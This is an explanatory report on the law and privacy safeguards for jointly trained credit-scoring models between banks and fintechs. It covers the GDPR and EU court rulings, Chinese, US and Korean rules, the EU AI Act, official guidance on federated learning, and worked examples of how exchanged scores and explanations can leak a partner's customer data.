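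In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won (roughly 4 million US dollars) and Apple about 2.4 billion won because users had not validly consented to the transfer of their data to Alipay. It also ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model. Kakao Pay had argued that it scrambled the identifiers before sending them. The country's Financial Supervisory Service replied that the company had used a public hash function without adding a random value, so anyone could hash guessed phone numbers and check for matches. Joint training projects that match customers by hashing identifiers this way have the same weakness.

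With vertical federated learning, Kakao Pay could have kept its users' payment histories on its own servers instead of giving Alipay a copy to store or reuse. The firms could still have matched all 40 million users without consent, including those whose scores Apple did not need. Apple would still have received a judgement about each person's finances, and Alipay might have reconstructed some of the payment histories from unprotected embeddings. But Kakao Pay would have kept its part of the model and could have switched it off to stop Alipay from producing new joint scores. Alipay could still have kept the embeddings and scores it had already received.

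## Laws on sharing customer data and scoring borrowers

The Kakao Pay case concerned payment records, but firms in a federated project exchange embeddings and gradients. If the law treats these numbers like the records they were computed from, the firms need a legal basis for each exchange and have to tell their customers about it.

### Whether an embedding is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Firms often replace names with codes and keep the key to themselves, a step called pseudonymisation. In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on whether coded data are still personal for someone who receives them without the key.

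In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that coded comments sent to the auditing firm Deloitte might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in another way, such as by cross-checking with other information. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected the comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent Deloitte 1,104 comments, each with a random code that only the Board could link to a name. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation in line with the GDPR.

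A bank in a joint credit model fails this test before training starts because it has already matched its customers with the fintech's. When the embedding for row 512 arrives, the bank knows that row 512 is Klara Jovel. Deloitte, by contrast, could read the comments but did not know whose they were. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, supports this reading. Under the guidelines, the question of how easily someone could identify a person arises only if nobody has done so yet. The guidelines are a draft and do not bind courts. Public consultation on them ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

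The fintech's embedding is therefore probably personal data when the bank holds it, even if no inverse network can recover a single attribute from it, because the bank uses it to judge a known person. Even the one-bit code in HashVFL would qualify. How much an attacker can reconstruct affects how much security the firms owe their customers, but not whether the GDPR applies.

An assessment agency that receives only row numbers, embeddings and labels looks more like Deloitte. But if it is also a credit bureau, it has files on many of the same people, and the month of a default and the size of the loan may be enough to identify a person in them. In that case, the Court's second condition fails. In the EDPB's view, if a company processes data on a bank's instructions and the bank can identify the customers, the data are personal for both.

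### Encrypted messages, batch sums and trained models

In SecureBoost, the fintech knows which customer each encrypted gradient belongs to but cannot read the gradient. In the Deloitte case, the names were secret and the content was readable, so the Court's ruling doesn't settle whether the encrypted gradients are personal data for the fintech. One view is that an unreadable number about a known person is still information about that person. The other is that the fintech learns nothing from it, so it can't be personal data for the fintech. The EDPB counts decryption by someone else as a means of identifying people if the parties are reasonably likely to use it. The gradients are certainly personal data for whoever holds the key, which in practice is often one of the two firms.

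The partners can add a contract clause that forbids anyone to decrypt messages or reconstruct attributes, but the EDPB accepts such terms only as a supplement to technical measures. Under the Court's case law, a means of identification doesn't count if the law forbids it and the risk is insignificant in practice. The EDPB does not extend this to contracts, because the parties can revise or ignore them. Even a statutory ban counts for less if there is evidence that nobody monitors it or that breaking it is profitable. Reconstruction from stored embeddings is hard to detect, so a regulator would have reason to doubt that any ban works.

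A gradient summed over a batch is aggregate data, which the EDPB considers personal if someone can extract information about an individual from it. Whether the gradient counts as personal data can therefore depend on the batch size, because the bank can solve for individual customers' data only if the batch is small enough.

For less obvious cases, the EDPB suggests that the firm produce the output with and without a person's record, then check whether an observer could draw the same conclusion about that person from both versions. If so, the conclusion comes from general patterns and doesn't make the output personal data. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that uses anonymised loan histories to infer that a new applicant is likely to default. The inference about the applicant is personal data, but the loan histories can remain anonymous.

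The same reasoning applies to the complete default model that a fintech can build with Fu and colleagues' attack. Under the EDPB's test, the model would not be personal data just because it can score people who were never in the training data. The bank would have lost something valuable but would have to rely on its contract or trade-secret law to object.

The EDPB also expects firms to treat anonymous data as personal again if identification later becomes realistic. A fintech that had classed its stored encrypted gradients as anonymous would have to reconsider if someone broke the encryption.

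### What the sender must tell its customers

The sender has duties even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. In the Banco Popular case, the Court held that the Board had to tell people about possible recipients when it collected their comments, and that only the Board's own ability to identify the commenters mattered. This duty is part of the relationship between the person and the organisation that collects the data, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Court also noted that consent is valid only if people had this information when they consented.

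This means that a fintech's privacy notice has to mention the bank, or at least lenders as a category, even if the fintech sends only coded embeddings to an agency that doesn't know customers' names. Most of the customers in a training set will have signed up years before the project, and the GDPR requires a firm to tell people before it starts using their data for a new purpose.

### A pending change to the definition

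In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers in February not to adopt the change, which they said would significantly narrow the concept. (The EDPS is the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions and was a party to the Banco Popular case.)

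The member states rejected it too. Their October 2026 position keeps the current definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). An earlier working paper by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, shows a possible version of this wording. It proposed a new Article 29a that would move some explanations from the GDPR's preamble into its binding text and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents other parties from identifying people. Parliament had not settled its position when the Council agreed its own, so the current definition still applies.

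Even the Commission's version would probably change little for a bank and a fintech, because each can identify the matched customers from its own records. It would matter more for a coordinator that receives only row numbers.

### The same question outside the EU

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers information about identified or identifiable people. It excludes anonymised information, but only if nobody can identify the person or reverse the process. Someone with the key can reverse encryption, so by the wording of the law encrypted gradients remain personal information. The law has no separate test for recipients without the key. South Korean law also treats pseudonymised data as personal information, although firms may use it for statistics and research without consent.

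The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 protects "nonpublic personal information" held by financial institutions. Its implementing regulation excludes aggregate or "blind" data without identifiers such as names and account numbers. An embedding labelled only with a row number looks like blind data, but the exclusion is hard to rely on if the recipient has a list that links every row to a name. The rules also protect the fact that someone is a customer, so they cover the result of the matching step before training begins. An online shop is not a financial institution, and its purchase records fall under state privacy laws, if any apply.

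The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definition after leaving the EU. British courts can take account of the Banco Popular ruling but do not have to follow it.

### Who is responsible

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Two organisations that decide this together are joint controllers. A bank and a fintech that agree to predict default, choose the attributes and divide the benefits fit that description well. The fintech can't avoid responsibility on the grounds that it never sees the labels, because the Court of Justice found in a 2018 case about a Facebook fan page that a party can be a joint controller without access to the data.

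Joint controllers must agree on each firm's responsibilities and make the main points of the agreement available to customers. Customers can exercise their rights against either firm, and if both were responsible for unlawful processing that caused damage, each can be liable for all the damage. If a bank employee reconstructs customers' deposits from embeddings, the fintech could therefore face the customers' claims.

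In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court held that a shop that embedded Facebook's "Like" button in its website was jointly responsible for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. By the same logic, the fintech would share responsibility for training and for computing scores, while the bank alone would be responsible for the loan decision. An agency that only follows instructions is a processor, with fewer duties, but it becomes a controller if it keeps the embeddings to improve its own products.

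In China, firms that jointly decide why and how to process personal data share liability for damage. The American rules have no equivalent of joint control, and each financial institution is responsible for its own disclosures.

### Permission to train together

Each controller in the EU needs one of six legal bases for its processing. Three are realistic for a joint credit model:

- **Consent** has to be specific and freely given, which is doubtful if the bank refuses to consider a loan without it. People can also withdraw it.
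- **Necessity for a contract** can cover the scoring of someone who has applied for a loan. It is a poor fit for training, because no customer's contract depends on the bank using the records of 27,000 others.
- **Legitimate interests** require the firms to weigh their own interest against the effects on customers. This is the most likely basis for training, and the attack experiments bear on it directly. A fintech that sends unprotected embeddings will find it harder to argue that customers have little to fear than one that uses secret sharing.

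The firms must also respect the purpose for which they collected the data. A shop records purchases to deliver goods and handle returns, not to help a bank decide on a mortgage. Without consent, the GDPR allows a new purpose only if it is compatible with the original one. Relevant factors include the link between the two purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. A customer refused credit because they once bought a cheap phone would have a good argument that the purposes are incompatible. A fintech lender that collected repayment records to assess credit has a stronger case that the purposes are compatible.

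China's law is stricter. It doesn't let firms rely on legitimate interests as a general legal basis for processing personal information, so most projects need consent. A firm that provides personal information to another firm must tell each person the recipient's name and contact details, the purpose and method of processing and the types of data involved. It must also obtain separate consent, and a single tick-box for all terms and conditions isn't enough. Financial-account information also counts as sensitive, so firms may process it only for a specific purpose and when strictly necessary.

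If an embedding for a matched customer is personal information, sending it to another firm is hard to distinguish from providing personal information. Supporters of federated learning sometimes argue that firms provide nothing to each other because the raw data never leave. The invoice centre in WeBank's project also kept ownership of its data, but that does not settle whether it provided information about individuals. WeBank and Everbright described their projects in 2019 and 2020, before this law took effect, so their accounts cannot show whether the projects would comply with it. Only an inspection, a court case or a company's own records can show whether a firm complies with a statute.

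In the United States, a bank or fintech lender that wants to share nonpublic personal information with an unaffiliated company must describe the sharing in a privacy notice and give customers a reasonable chance to opt out. It may then share the information of customers who don't. The opt-out does not apply in some cases, such as when a service provider works under a contract that restricts its use of the data, or when the customer has agreed to the disclosure. A coordinator that only runs the computation may qualify as a service provider, but a fintech that keeps a better model for its own lending probably doesn't. The recipient also faces limits on reusing the data or passing them on.

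South Korea's credit-information law generally requires consent before a lender passes on personal credit information. Companies can combine pseudonymised customer datasets without consent, but only through a specialist institution designated by the government. Private set intersection is meant to match customers without such an intermediary. A Korean project would have to establish whether matching customers without pooling the tables counts as combining datasets.

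### When the coordinator counts as a credit bureau

In China, a company needs a licence to collect, process and supply credit information about individuals as a business, and financial institutions may not buy the service from an unlicensed company. Under rules from the People's Bank of China, the central bank, credit information has since January 2022 included the information lenders use to judge someone's creditworthiness and analysis derived from it. Firms had until the end of June 2023 to adjust. By the end of 2024, the central bank had licensed only three bureaus for individuals: Baihang, Pudao and Qiantang.

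In 2021 the central bank also told the large internet platforms to stop passing borrowers' data directly to lenders and to send it through a licensed bureau instead. An embedding is a processed form of borrower data that a bank uses to judge credit, so exchanging embeddings directly between a platform and a bank probably violates this instruction, however well the firms encrypt them.

The routing requirement creates a technical problem by adding the bureau to the project. If the bureau runs the top model, it can try the attacks that Yang and colleagues tested. If it only relays encrypted messages, it can't check whether the data it passes on is accurate or answer a borrower who disputes it.

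Another Chinese rule makes the first option risky for the bureau. Under regulations from 2013, bureaus may not collect data on people's income, deposits, securities, insurance, property or tax payments unless they warn those people of possible adverse consequences and get their written consent. The list includes the main attributes in the running example, the bank's income data and the fintech's deposit data. A bureau that used embeddings to reconstruct deposits could reasonably be accused of collecting them.

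The US has no licence of this kind. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a company is a consumer reporting agency if it regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers, for a fee or on a cooperative nonprofit basis, in order to supply reports to others. A report is any communication of information bearing on someone's creditworthiness or personal characteristics that a lender uses, or expects to use, to decide on credit. The definition follows what the company does, so the three kinds of coordinator come out differently:

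| Coordinator's job | Likely status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Distributes keys and decrypts sums over a batch | Probably not an agency, since it supplies no information about any one person |
| Relays encrypted messages it cannot read | Doubtful, since it neither assembles nor evaluates what it carries |
| Runs the top model and sells the bank a default probability for each applicant | Very probably an agency |

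The Act excludes reports that contain only the sender's own transactions and experiences with a customer, such as deposits held at a fintech and loans repaid to it. The fintech loses this exemption if it mixes in data from a broker, and an embedding can combine both kinds of data so thoroughly that nobody can separate them afterwards. To keep the exemption, the fintech should train its bottom model on its own records only.

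An agency may supply reports only for purposes listed in the Act, such as a credit transaction with the person concerned. The list has no general entry for developing models. The agency must also follow reasonable procedures to ensure maximum possible accuracy, show people their files, and investigate disputes, usually within 30 days. These duties are hard to meet if the agency cannot read the data it holds. If an applicant complains that her deposits are wrong, an agency with only an embedding has 100 numbers that neither she nor its staff can interpret. It would have to ask the fintech to check the deposits, recompute the embedding and send it again, and the contract would have to require the fintech to do this within the deadline.

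In the UK, a company that provides credit references needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority, and South Korea licenses its credit-rating companies. The EU has no common licence for credit bureaus and regulates them mainly through the GDPR.

### What a rejected applicant must be told

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It explained the general method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision to refuse the loan. The GDPR restricts decisions that seriously affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. The lender could say that an employee had decided, and SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied a number, so neither would have had to answer for the automated scoring.

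In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An agency that runs the top model can therefore be responsible for the decision even if it never deals with the applicant. A fintech that condenses its data into a single risk score to limit what the bank can learn is closer to SCHUFA's position than one that sends an embedding of 100 numbers, since the embedding isn't a probability of anything.

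The second case began when an Austrian mobile-phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach that result. A complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, but it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If a company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

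Member states had to apply a new EU directive on consumer credit through their national laws from 20 November 2026. It gives applicants a right to human involvement if their credit assessment used automated processing, as the table shows. It also bars lenders from using social networks as a source of information for the assessment, so a fintech should expect to leave attributes drawn from social-media activity out of the joint model.

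| Where | What a rejected applicant can obtain |
|---|---|
| EU | Notice of the rejection and of any automated processing; a clear explanation of the assessment; a chance to comment; a review by a person |
| US | The specific main reasons, within 30 days of a complete application or on request; the score and the agency's name if the lender used a consumer report |
| China | An explanation of an automated decision with a major effect, and the right to refuse a decision made only by automated means |
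| UK | Information about a significant automated decision, human intervention and a way to contest it; the name of any credit reference agency whose information led to the refusal |
| South Korea | Whether an automated assessment took place, its result and main criteria; a chance to submit favourable information or ask for a new assessment |

American rules are the most detailed about the reasons a lender must give for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, doesn't allow a lender to say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary requires the lender to give the actual reasons, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to credit. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". If the refusal was based on information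 from a company that is not a consumer reporting agency, such as an exempt fintech, the applicant can also ask what kind of information it was.

### How the explanation reveals the partner's data

These rules conflict with the purpose of a federated model. In a split network, the bank sees an embedding of the fintech's data and can't tell that low deposits led to a refusal. The bank needs the fintech's help to state the reasons, and the fintech's answer reveals information that the protocol was meant to keep from the bank. Reporting one combined contribution for all of the fintech's data would limit the leak, but "information from our partner" is probably too vague to count as a specific reason in the US.

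Even a list without any figures can reveal a lot. Take the earlier regression model with two fintech attributes:

total = 1.8 − 0.02 × age − 0.3 × income − 0.25 × deposits − 0.1 × purchases

with income and deposits in thousands. An applicant aged 25 earns 2,000, has deposits of 4,000 and makes 3 purchases a month. Her total is −0.6, which is a default probability of 0.354, and the bank's limit is 0.20. From this score alone, if nobody makes more than 10 purchases, the bank can conclude only that her deposits lie between about 1,200 and 5,200.

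One method in the commentary to Regulation B compares each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose that these applicants are on average 40 years old, earn 2,500, have deposits of 5,000 and make 4 purchases, and that the bank knows these averages. The applicant's shortfalls are:

- age: 0.02 × 15 = 0.30
- deposits: 0.25 × 1 = 0.25
- income: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- purchases: 0.1 × 1 = 0.10

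The fintech helps the bank rank the reasons: age, deposits, income, purchases. The bank can calculate the shortfalls for age and income itself. Deposits rank between them, so the deposit shortfall is between 0.15 and 0.30, which puts deposits between 3,800 and 4,400. Purchases rank last, so their shortfall is below 0.15, which means more than 2.5 purchases. The score then limits purchases to at most 3.5. Purchases are whole numbers, so there were 3, and the equation for the score gives deposits of 4,006. The ranking has let the bank work out both hidden attributes almost exactly.

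The kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested can leak just as much, depending on its wording. The applicant's total has to fall by 0.786 to bring her probability down to 0.20, which takes 3,145 more in deposits. The bank can calculate the 3,145 from the score and the weight. If the explanation reads "you would have been approved with deposits of 7,145", the bank can subtract 3,145 and learn that she has 4,000. If it reads "you would have been approved with 3,145 more in deposits", the bank learns nothing new about her, and she can still act on it. But a bank that didn't know the weight could calculate it from the second version and use it on other applicants.

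The applicant already knows her own deposits, so the fintech could explain the refusal to her directly and leave the bank out. In the EU, joint controllers can divide their tasks in this way, but if she asks for a review by a person, the bank employee who reconsiders the refusal needs to see what led to it. The arrangement is harder still in the US, because Regulation B requires lenders to keep for 25 months a copy of the written reasons they give consumers. The procedure from the Dun & Bradstreet case, in which a regulator or court examines the secret information, was designed to protect a company's secrets from the customer. It does not address a partner's wish to hide the customer's data from the bank.

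The firms can therefore manage the conflict most easily by limiting what the fintech discloses. If it gives reasons only for applicants the bank has refused, and only in the detail the law requires, the bank learns about those people and not about the whole portfolio. The firms would also have to tell applicants that an explanation or review may reveal the fintech's data about them to the bank.

### The EU AI Act

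The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The models of Everbright and JD Finance would be high-risk under this rule if the companies used them in the EU, but Ant's fraud model with a merchant would not.

The duties for such systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a revised timetable on 7 May, according to the law firm Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026), and Parliament approved the package in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The German trade magazine IT Finanzmagazin gives the new date for credit scoring as 2 December 2027 in *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) ("Only a year left for the bias test in credit scoring").

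Under the EU AI Act, a company's duties depend on its role. A provider, which develops a scoring system or substantially changes one, is responsible for risk management, data quality, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. A deployer, which only uses the system, must monitor it and ensure human oversight. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

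A split model makes these roles hard to assign. The bank trains the top model and puts the system to use, so it is probably both a provider and a deployer. It has to answer for the quality of the data but can't inspect the fintech's columns for errors or gaps. The fintech develops half of the system and may never see a score. If the two firms retrain the model every six months, as WeBank planned to, a new bottom model from the fintech might count as a substantial change. Under the contract, the fintech will have to give the bank documentation of its data, such as error rates, sources and dates, that the bank can check without seeing the records.

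Banks also have to look for bias, which may require data they normally avoid, such as ethnicity or health. Since July 2026, an amendment to the Act has allowed providers and deployers to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must pseudonymise the data, control access strictly, delete it after the test and document their reasons. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, advises banks to start testing now, because retraining a biased model takes months.

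Bias in a joint model is easier to detect than to trace to its source. The bank can compare scores and defaults across groups without seeing any of the fintech's attributes. If one group has worse scores than its repayment record justifies, the cause may be a shopping attribute that stands in for ethnicity. To check this, the bank would have to send the fintech each customer's group, or the fintech would have to show the bank its columns, and either step would reveal sensitive information to a partner. The firms could instead calculate the correlations between attributes and groups under secret sharing, so that each side sees only the totals for a group.

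## Official guidance and a worked set of safeguards for a joint project

Data-protection law makes a bank and a fintech responsible for the numbers they exchange, but it does not specify who should hold the decryption key or how many customers to put in a training batch. Regulators and standards bodies have published more specific, non-binding advice. Most of it concerns people in the training data, so it gives the bank little help with the exact score it receives for each applicant.

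### Advice for firms that hold different columns

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023) for organisations that use large sets of personal data, including those in finance. Its chapter *Federated learning* describes parties that each train a model on their own records and then combine the results, which suits several banks with the same columns for different customers. The chapter does not cover a fintech that has no default labels and so could not train a credit model alone. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of a change in UK law.

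The European Union's *Federated Learning* (2025), which the EDPS wrote with Spain's data-protection agency, defines vertical training but otherwise deals mainly with models that each party trains locally. It is not an EDPS policy position. It describes reconstructing training data from exchanged weights and gradients as complicated and possible for only a fraction of the data. A lender should not assume the same of embeddings, which Yang and colleagues could largely reverse. Two other points in the document apply directly to a joint credit model. Firms should not assume that the exchanged numbers are anonymous, and they should assess the risk when they first design the system.

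The most relevant official advice is in a series of posts by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The unit's *Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) uses the example of a bank with transaction records and a credit reporting agency with credit ratings. It explains that the two generally cannot train separate models on their own columns and combine the models afterwards, so they have to link their customers' records before training.

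NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* covers this matching step. Some forms of private set intersection reveal only how many customers match, but training usually needs the matching rows, so firms have to use a form that reveals more. The post also describes Bloom filters, in which the fintech runs each customer's identifier through several hash functions. Each function picks a position in a long string of bits, and the fintech sets those bits to 1. The bank looks up the positions for its own customers, and a customer matches if all of those bits are 1. Different identifiers can share positions, so some people match by accident, which makes the bank less sure that any given match is a real shared customer.

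Accidental matches give little protection when the firms share many customers. Suppose 1 per cent of the bank's customers who do not use the fintech match by accident. If 1 per cent of the bank's customers use the fintech, about half of the matches are real. If 30 per cent do, 98 per cent of the matches are real, and the bank learns nearly as much as it would from an exact list. NIST advises designers to judge such leaks against a threat model, which describes the attackers the system must withstand.

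### Advice on the coordinator

The ICO treats a trusted third party as a requirement when a central server runs the training, but it also recommends protecting the data from that server. For example, it suggests encryption that lets the server read the combined model only after enough parties have contributed. Combining contributions hides each one well when there are a thousand phones, but with only one bank and one fintech, either firm can subtract its own part from the total and read the other's.

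A Chinese white paper, *联邦学习技术金融应用白皮书* ("White paper on financial applications of federated learning"), defines the coordinator as an organisation that helps with the computation and stores no data. This definition is not enough to protect customers, because a coordinator with the decryption key could read each message as it arrived without storing it.

The Payment & Clearing Association of China's (中国支付清算协会) *Testing specification on secure multi-party computation financial application* (2021) sets requirements that testers can check. WeBank, Alipay and JD's technology arm helped to draft the specification, which builds on JR/T 0196-2020, a standard for secure computation in finance. A system needs at least two data providers and two computing parties. The computing parties must be unable to extract anyone's private data, and must clear their intermediate values. Where the test of separate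 control applies, each computer must belong to a different organisation.

The specification also requires a published proof or an expert review of the protocol, and a computational security level of at least 112 bits, meaning an attack should take about 2¹¹² operations. A 2,048-bit Paillier key is conventionally rated at 112 bits, so it exactly meets this minimum. For systems that claim to withstand dishonest parties, the tester replaces correct messages with random numbers and checks that the computation stops. This test would not catch a bank that hides customer codes in SecureBoost's unused digits, because the sums remain valid.

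### Advice on scores and noise

The Chinese specification defines secure computation as protecting everything except the result and whatever can be derived from it. A system therefore still passes if the bank can derive deposits of 8,000 from a score of 0.168. Li, Ranbaduge and Ng (2024), in *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence*, set the same limit on what secure computation protects in general. The specification has an optional check for computations whose own logic exposes private data, which could catch this problem. A fintech that buys such a system can insist on the check.

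British and American advice also warns about outputs. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Privacy attacks in federated learning* (2024) explains that a trained model is vulnerable even if the training was completely protected. It recommends differential privacy during training, which does not protect a new applicant.

Differential privacy noise is also harder to add when the firms hold different columns. According to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), the parties have to add it after matching their records, because noisy identifiers would no longer match. Either a trusted participant adds the noise, or the parties add it using encryption or secure multi-party computation. In a project with two firms, a bank that adds the noise knows its value and can subtract it. If both firms add noise, each can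 subtract its own and is left with only the other's, so each has to add the full amount. The combined noise then has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of one firm's noise. According to the same post, regression models and decision trees usually stay accurate under differential privacy more easily than neural networks, which is a reason for a lender to prefer a scorecard.

Suppliers often advertise a value of ε without saying what it covers. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guide to judging such claims. The draft (NIST, 2023) lists what a guarantee depends on besides ε, including whose data it protects, whether the software is correct, and who has access to the raw records. Suppose a supplier offers ε = 1, each training run makes 30 passes through the data, and the firms retrain six times during the contract. If the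 figure covers the whole contract, the total is 1. If it covers one run, the simple total is 6. If it covers one pass, the simple total is 180, which gives no meaningful protection.

The table compares how the main documents treat the three issues.

| Guidance | Different columns | Curious coordinator | Leakage through scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Not covered | Recommends encryption, but expects a trusted third party | A general warning about outputs, in a separate post |
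| NIST and the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit | Covered, including matching | A trusted participant or cryptography | Only what a model reveals about its training data |
| European Union | Defined briefly | Safeguards for the central server | Only what a model reveals about its training data |
| 中国支付清算协会 (China) | Tests joint computation in general | Tests whether computing parties can read data | Exempts whatever follows from the result |

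### Controls for the bank and the fintech

The next table applies the evidence to the running example, in which the bank has the labels, ages and incomes, and the fintech has deposits and purchases. The last column gives the basis for each control. "Judgement" means that no proof or experiment shows that the control works.

| Stage | Leak | Control | Who carries it out | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
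| Coordinator and key | The key holder reads each customer's figures | Keep the key away from the labels, or split it between the firms | Both firms, before any data move | Experiment for the attack; judgement that a third party will not collude |
| Matching | The shared list shows who borrows from the bank | Private set intersection, with a limit on list size | Fintech counts the bank's requests | Proof for people outside the overlap; judgement for those in it |
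| Attribute selection | One score reveals a single attribute, or several that move together | Measure how well the fintech's total predicts each attribute | Fintech | Proof for one attribute; calculation on its own records for several |
| Training | Readable gradients expose individual customers | Secret sharing, or masked gradients and large batches | Both firms, with identical software | Proof for secret sharing; judgement that a large batch is safe |
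| Before launch | Leaks that the proofs do not cover | Attack the system's own messages | Fintech for attributes, bank for labels | Experiment |
| Scoring | Scores reveal deposits, and repeated requests add detail | Applicant's approval, one stored answer, rounded scores, a query limit | Fintech | Proof and experiment for some attacks; judgement for the limits |
| Monitoring | Hidden codes, or reconstruction on a private computer | Recompute a sample of messages and inspect systems | Independent auditor | Calculation for the sample; judgement for inspections |
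| End of contract | Kept models, embeddings and lists | Delete them and destroy the keys | Each firm, with the auditor | Proof for secret shares; judgement for readable copies |

### Who holds the key

In encrypted regression, the bank's messages contain the labels and the fintech's contain a weighted sum of each customer's deposits and purchases, so neither firm should hold the whole key. A third party can hold the key if it has no labels, no files on the same people and no owner in common with either firm. This usually excludes credit bureaus, because they have files on the same people. It also excludes sister companies, one of which may have held the key in Everbright's project.

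The firms can instead split the key so that decryption requires both of them and the bank cannot open the fintech's stored messages on its own. The bank could still hide extra sums in an ordinary decryption request, as in Hu and colleagues' attack, because the fintech cannot see what it is helping to decrypt.

In SecureBoost, the bank can safely hold both the key and the labels, because the encrypted messages contain its own gradients. The remaining risk is that the bank tampers with the gradients it encrypts.

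Secret sharing between the two firms' own computers is the best-supported choice for a model of this size, and it needs no third-party key holder. For a regression on 30,000 customers and 15 columns, masking the records once takes about 3.6 megabytes of traffic, which is a small obstacle. If the law requires a licensed bureau between the firms, the bureau can relay messages that it cannot read.

### Matching customers and choosing attributes

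In the blind-signature method, the fintech cannot read the identifiers it signs, but it can count them. If the bank has 100,000 borrowers and asks for 5 million signatures, it is probably testing phone numbers. The contract should state the size of the list, and the fintech's server should refuse to sign more than that. The bank could still replace 1,000 borrowers with other people it is curious about, so an auditor should compare the submitted list with the loan book.

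The bank can also reveal less by matching a random third of its borrowers. In the earlier example, the fintech would then learn of only 10,000 of the 30,000 borrowers the two firms share, but sampling errors in training would be about 1.7 times as large.

Before agreeing to a set of attributes, the fintech should check how strongly they are correlated. Suppose it contributes deposits, savings and card spending, which have equal influence on the score, and every pair has a correlation of r. A bank that knows the weights can calculate the fintech's total from a score, and that total explains a share (1 + 2r)/3 of the variance in deposits. The share is 33 per cent if the attributes are uncorrelated and 93 per cent if r is 0.9. If deposits have a standard deviation of 2,000, the bank's typical error in estimating them falls from about 1,600 to about 500 between these two cases.

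If the firms removed savings and card spending because they duplicate deposits, the leak would get worse, since the bank can recover a single remaining attribute exactly. Adding attributes unrelated to deposits helps, provided they also predict default. With ten unrelated attributes of equal influence, the total explains only 10 per cent of the variation in each. The firms should also run Luo and colleagues' suggested secure check for fintech columns that the bank's data already predict.

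### Training settings

If the firms use encrypted regression instead of secret sharing, each sees its own gradient unencrypted, and the batch size matters. A dishonest firm with a 2,048-bit key can create 31 equations per attribute, so a batch should contain more than 31 times as many customers as the larger firm has attributes. A batch of 1,024 is enough for up to 33 attributes. A partner with 200 attributes, like WeBank's invoice centre, would need a batch of more than 6,200 customers. The software should also merge any small leftover batch into the previous one.

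Hu and colleagues proved that small batches are unsafe, but large batches may be unsafe too. A firm with too few equations for an exact solution can still narrow down the possible values if it knows an attribute's range or that every label is one of two values.

A split neural network is harder to protect. In Yang and colleagues' tests, noise weak enough to preserve the score left most of the record readable. A lender that cannot keep the embeddings under secret sharing should use a simpler model, unless a leakage test shows that its own design is safe.

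### A leakage test before launch

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a guest post by the ICO, recommends an impact assessment and a "motivated intruder" test at each stage of the data's life. In UK guidance, a motivated intruder is a reasonably competent person without specialist skills who tries to identify someone in the data. A bank's data scientists have specialist skills and already know whose embedding they hold, so each firm should test what its partner can learn about a person whose identity the partner already knows.

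For the fintech's attributes, the test could go like this:

1. The fintech runs a trial without protections and trains an inverse network on 64 customers. If the network cannot beat guessing a typical value for everyone else, the attack is faulty and the test cannot continue.
2. It switches on the protections and trains the network again.
3. It compares the two errors with the error from guessing a typical value, in money.
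4. It runs a separate test on the final scores, since protections for embeddings do not affect them.

The first step guards against the failed training that probably spoiled some of the published tests.

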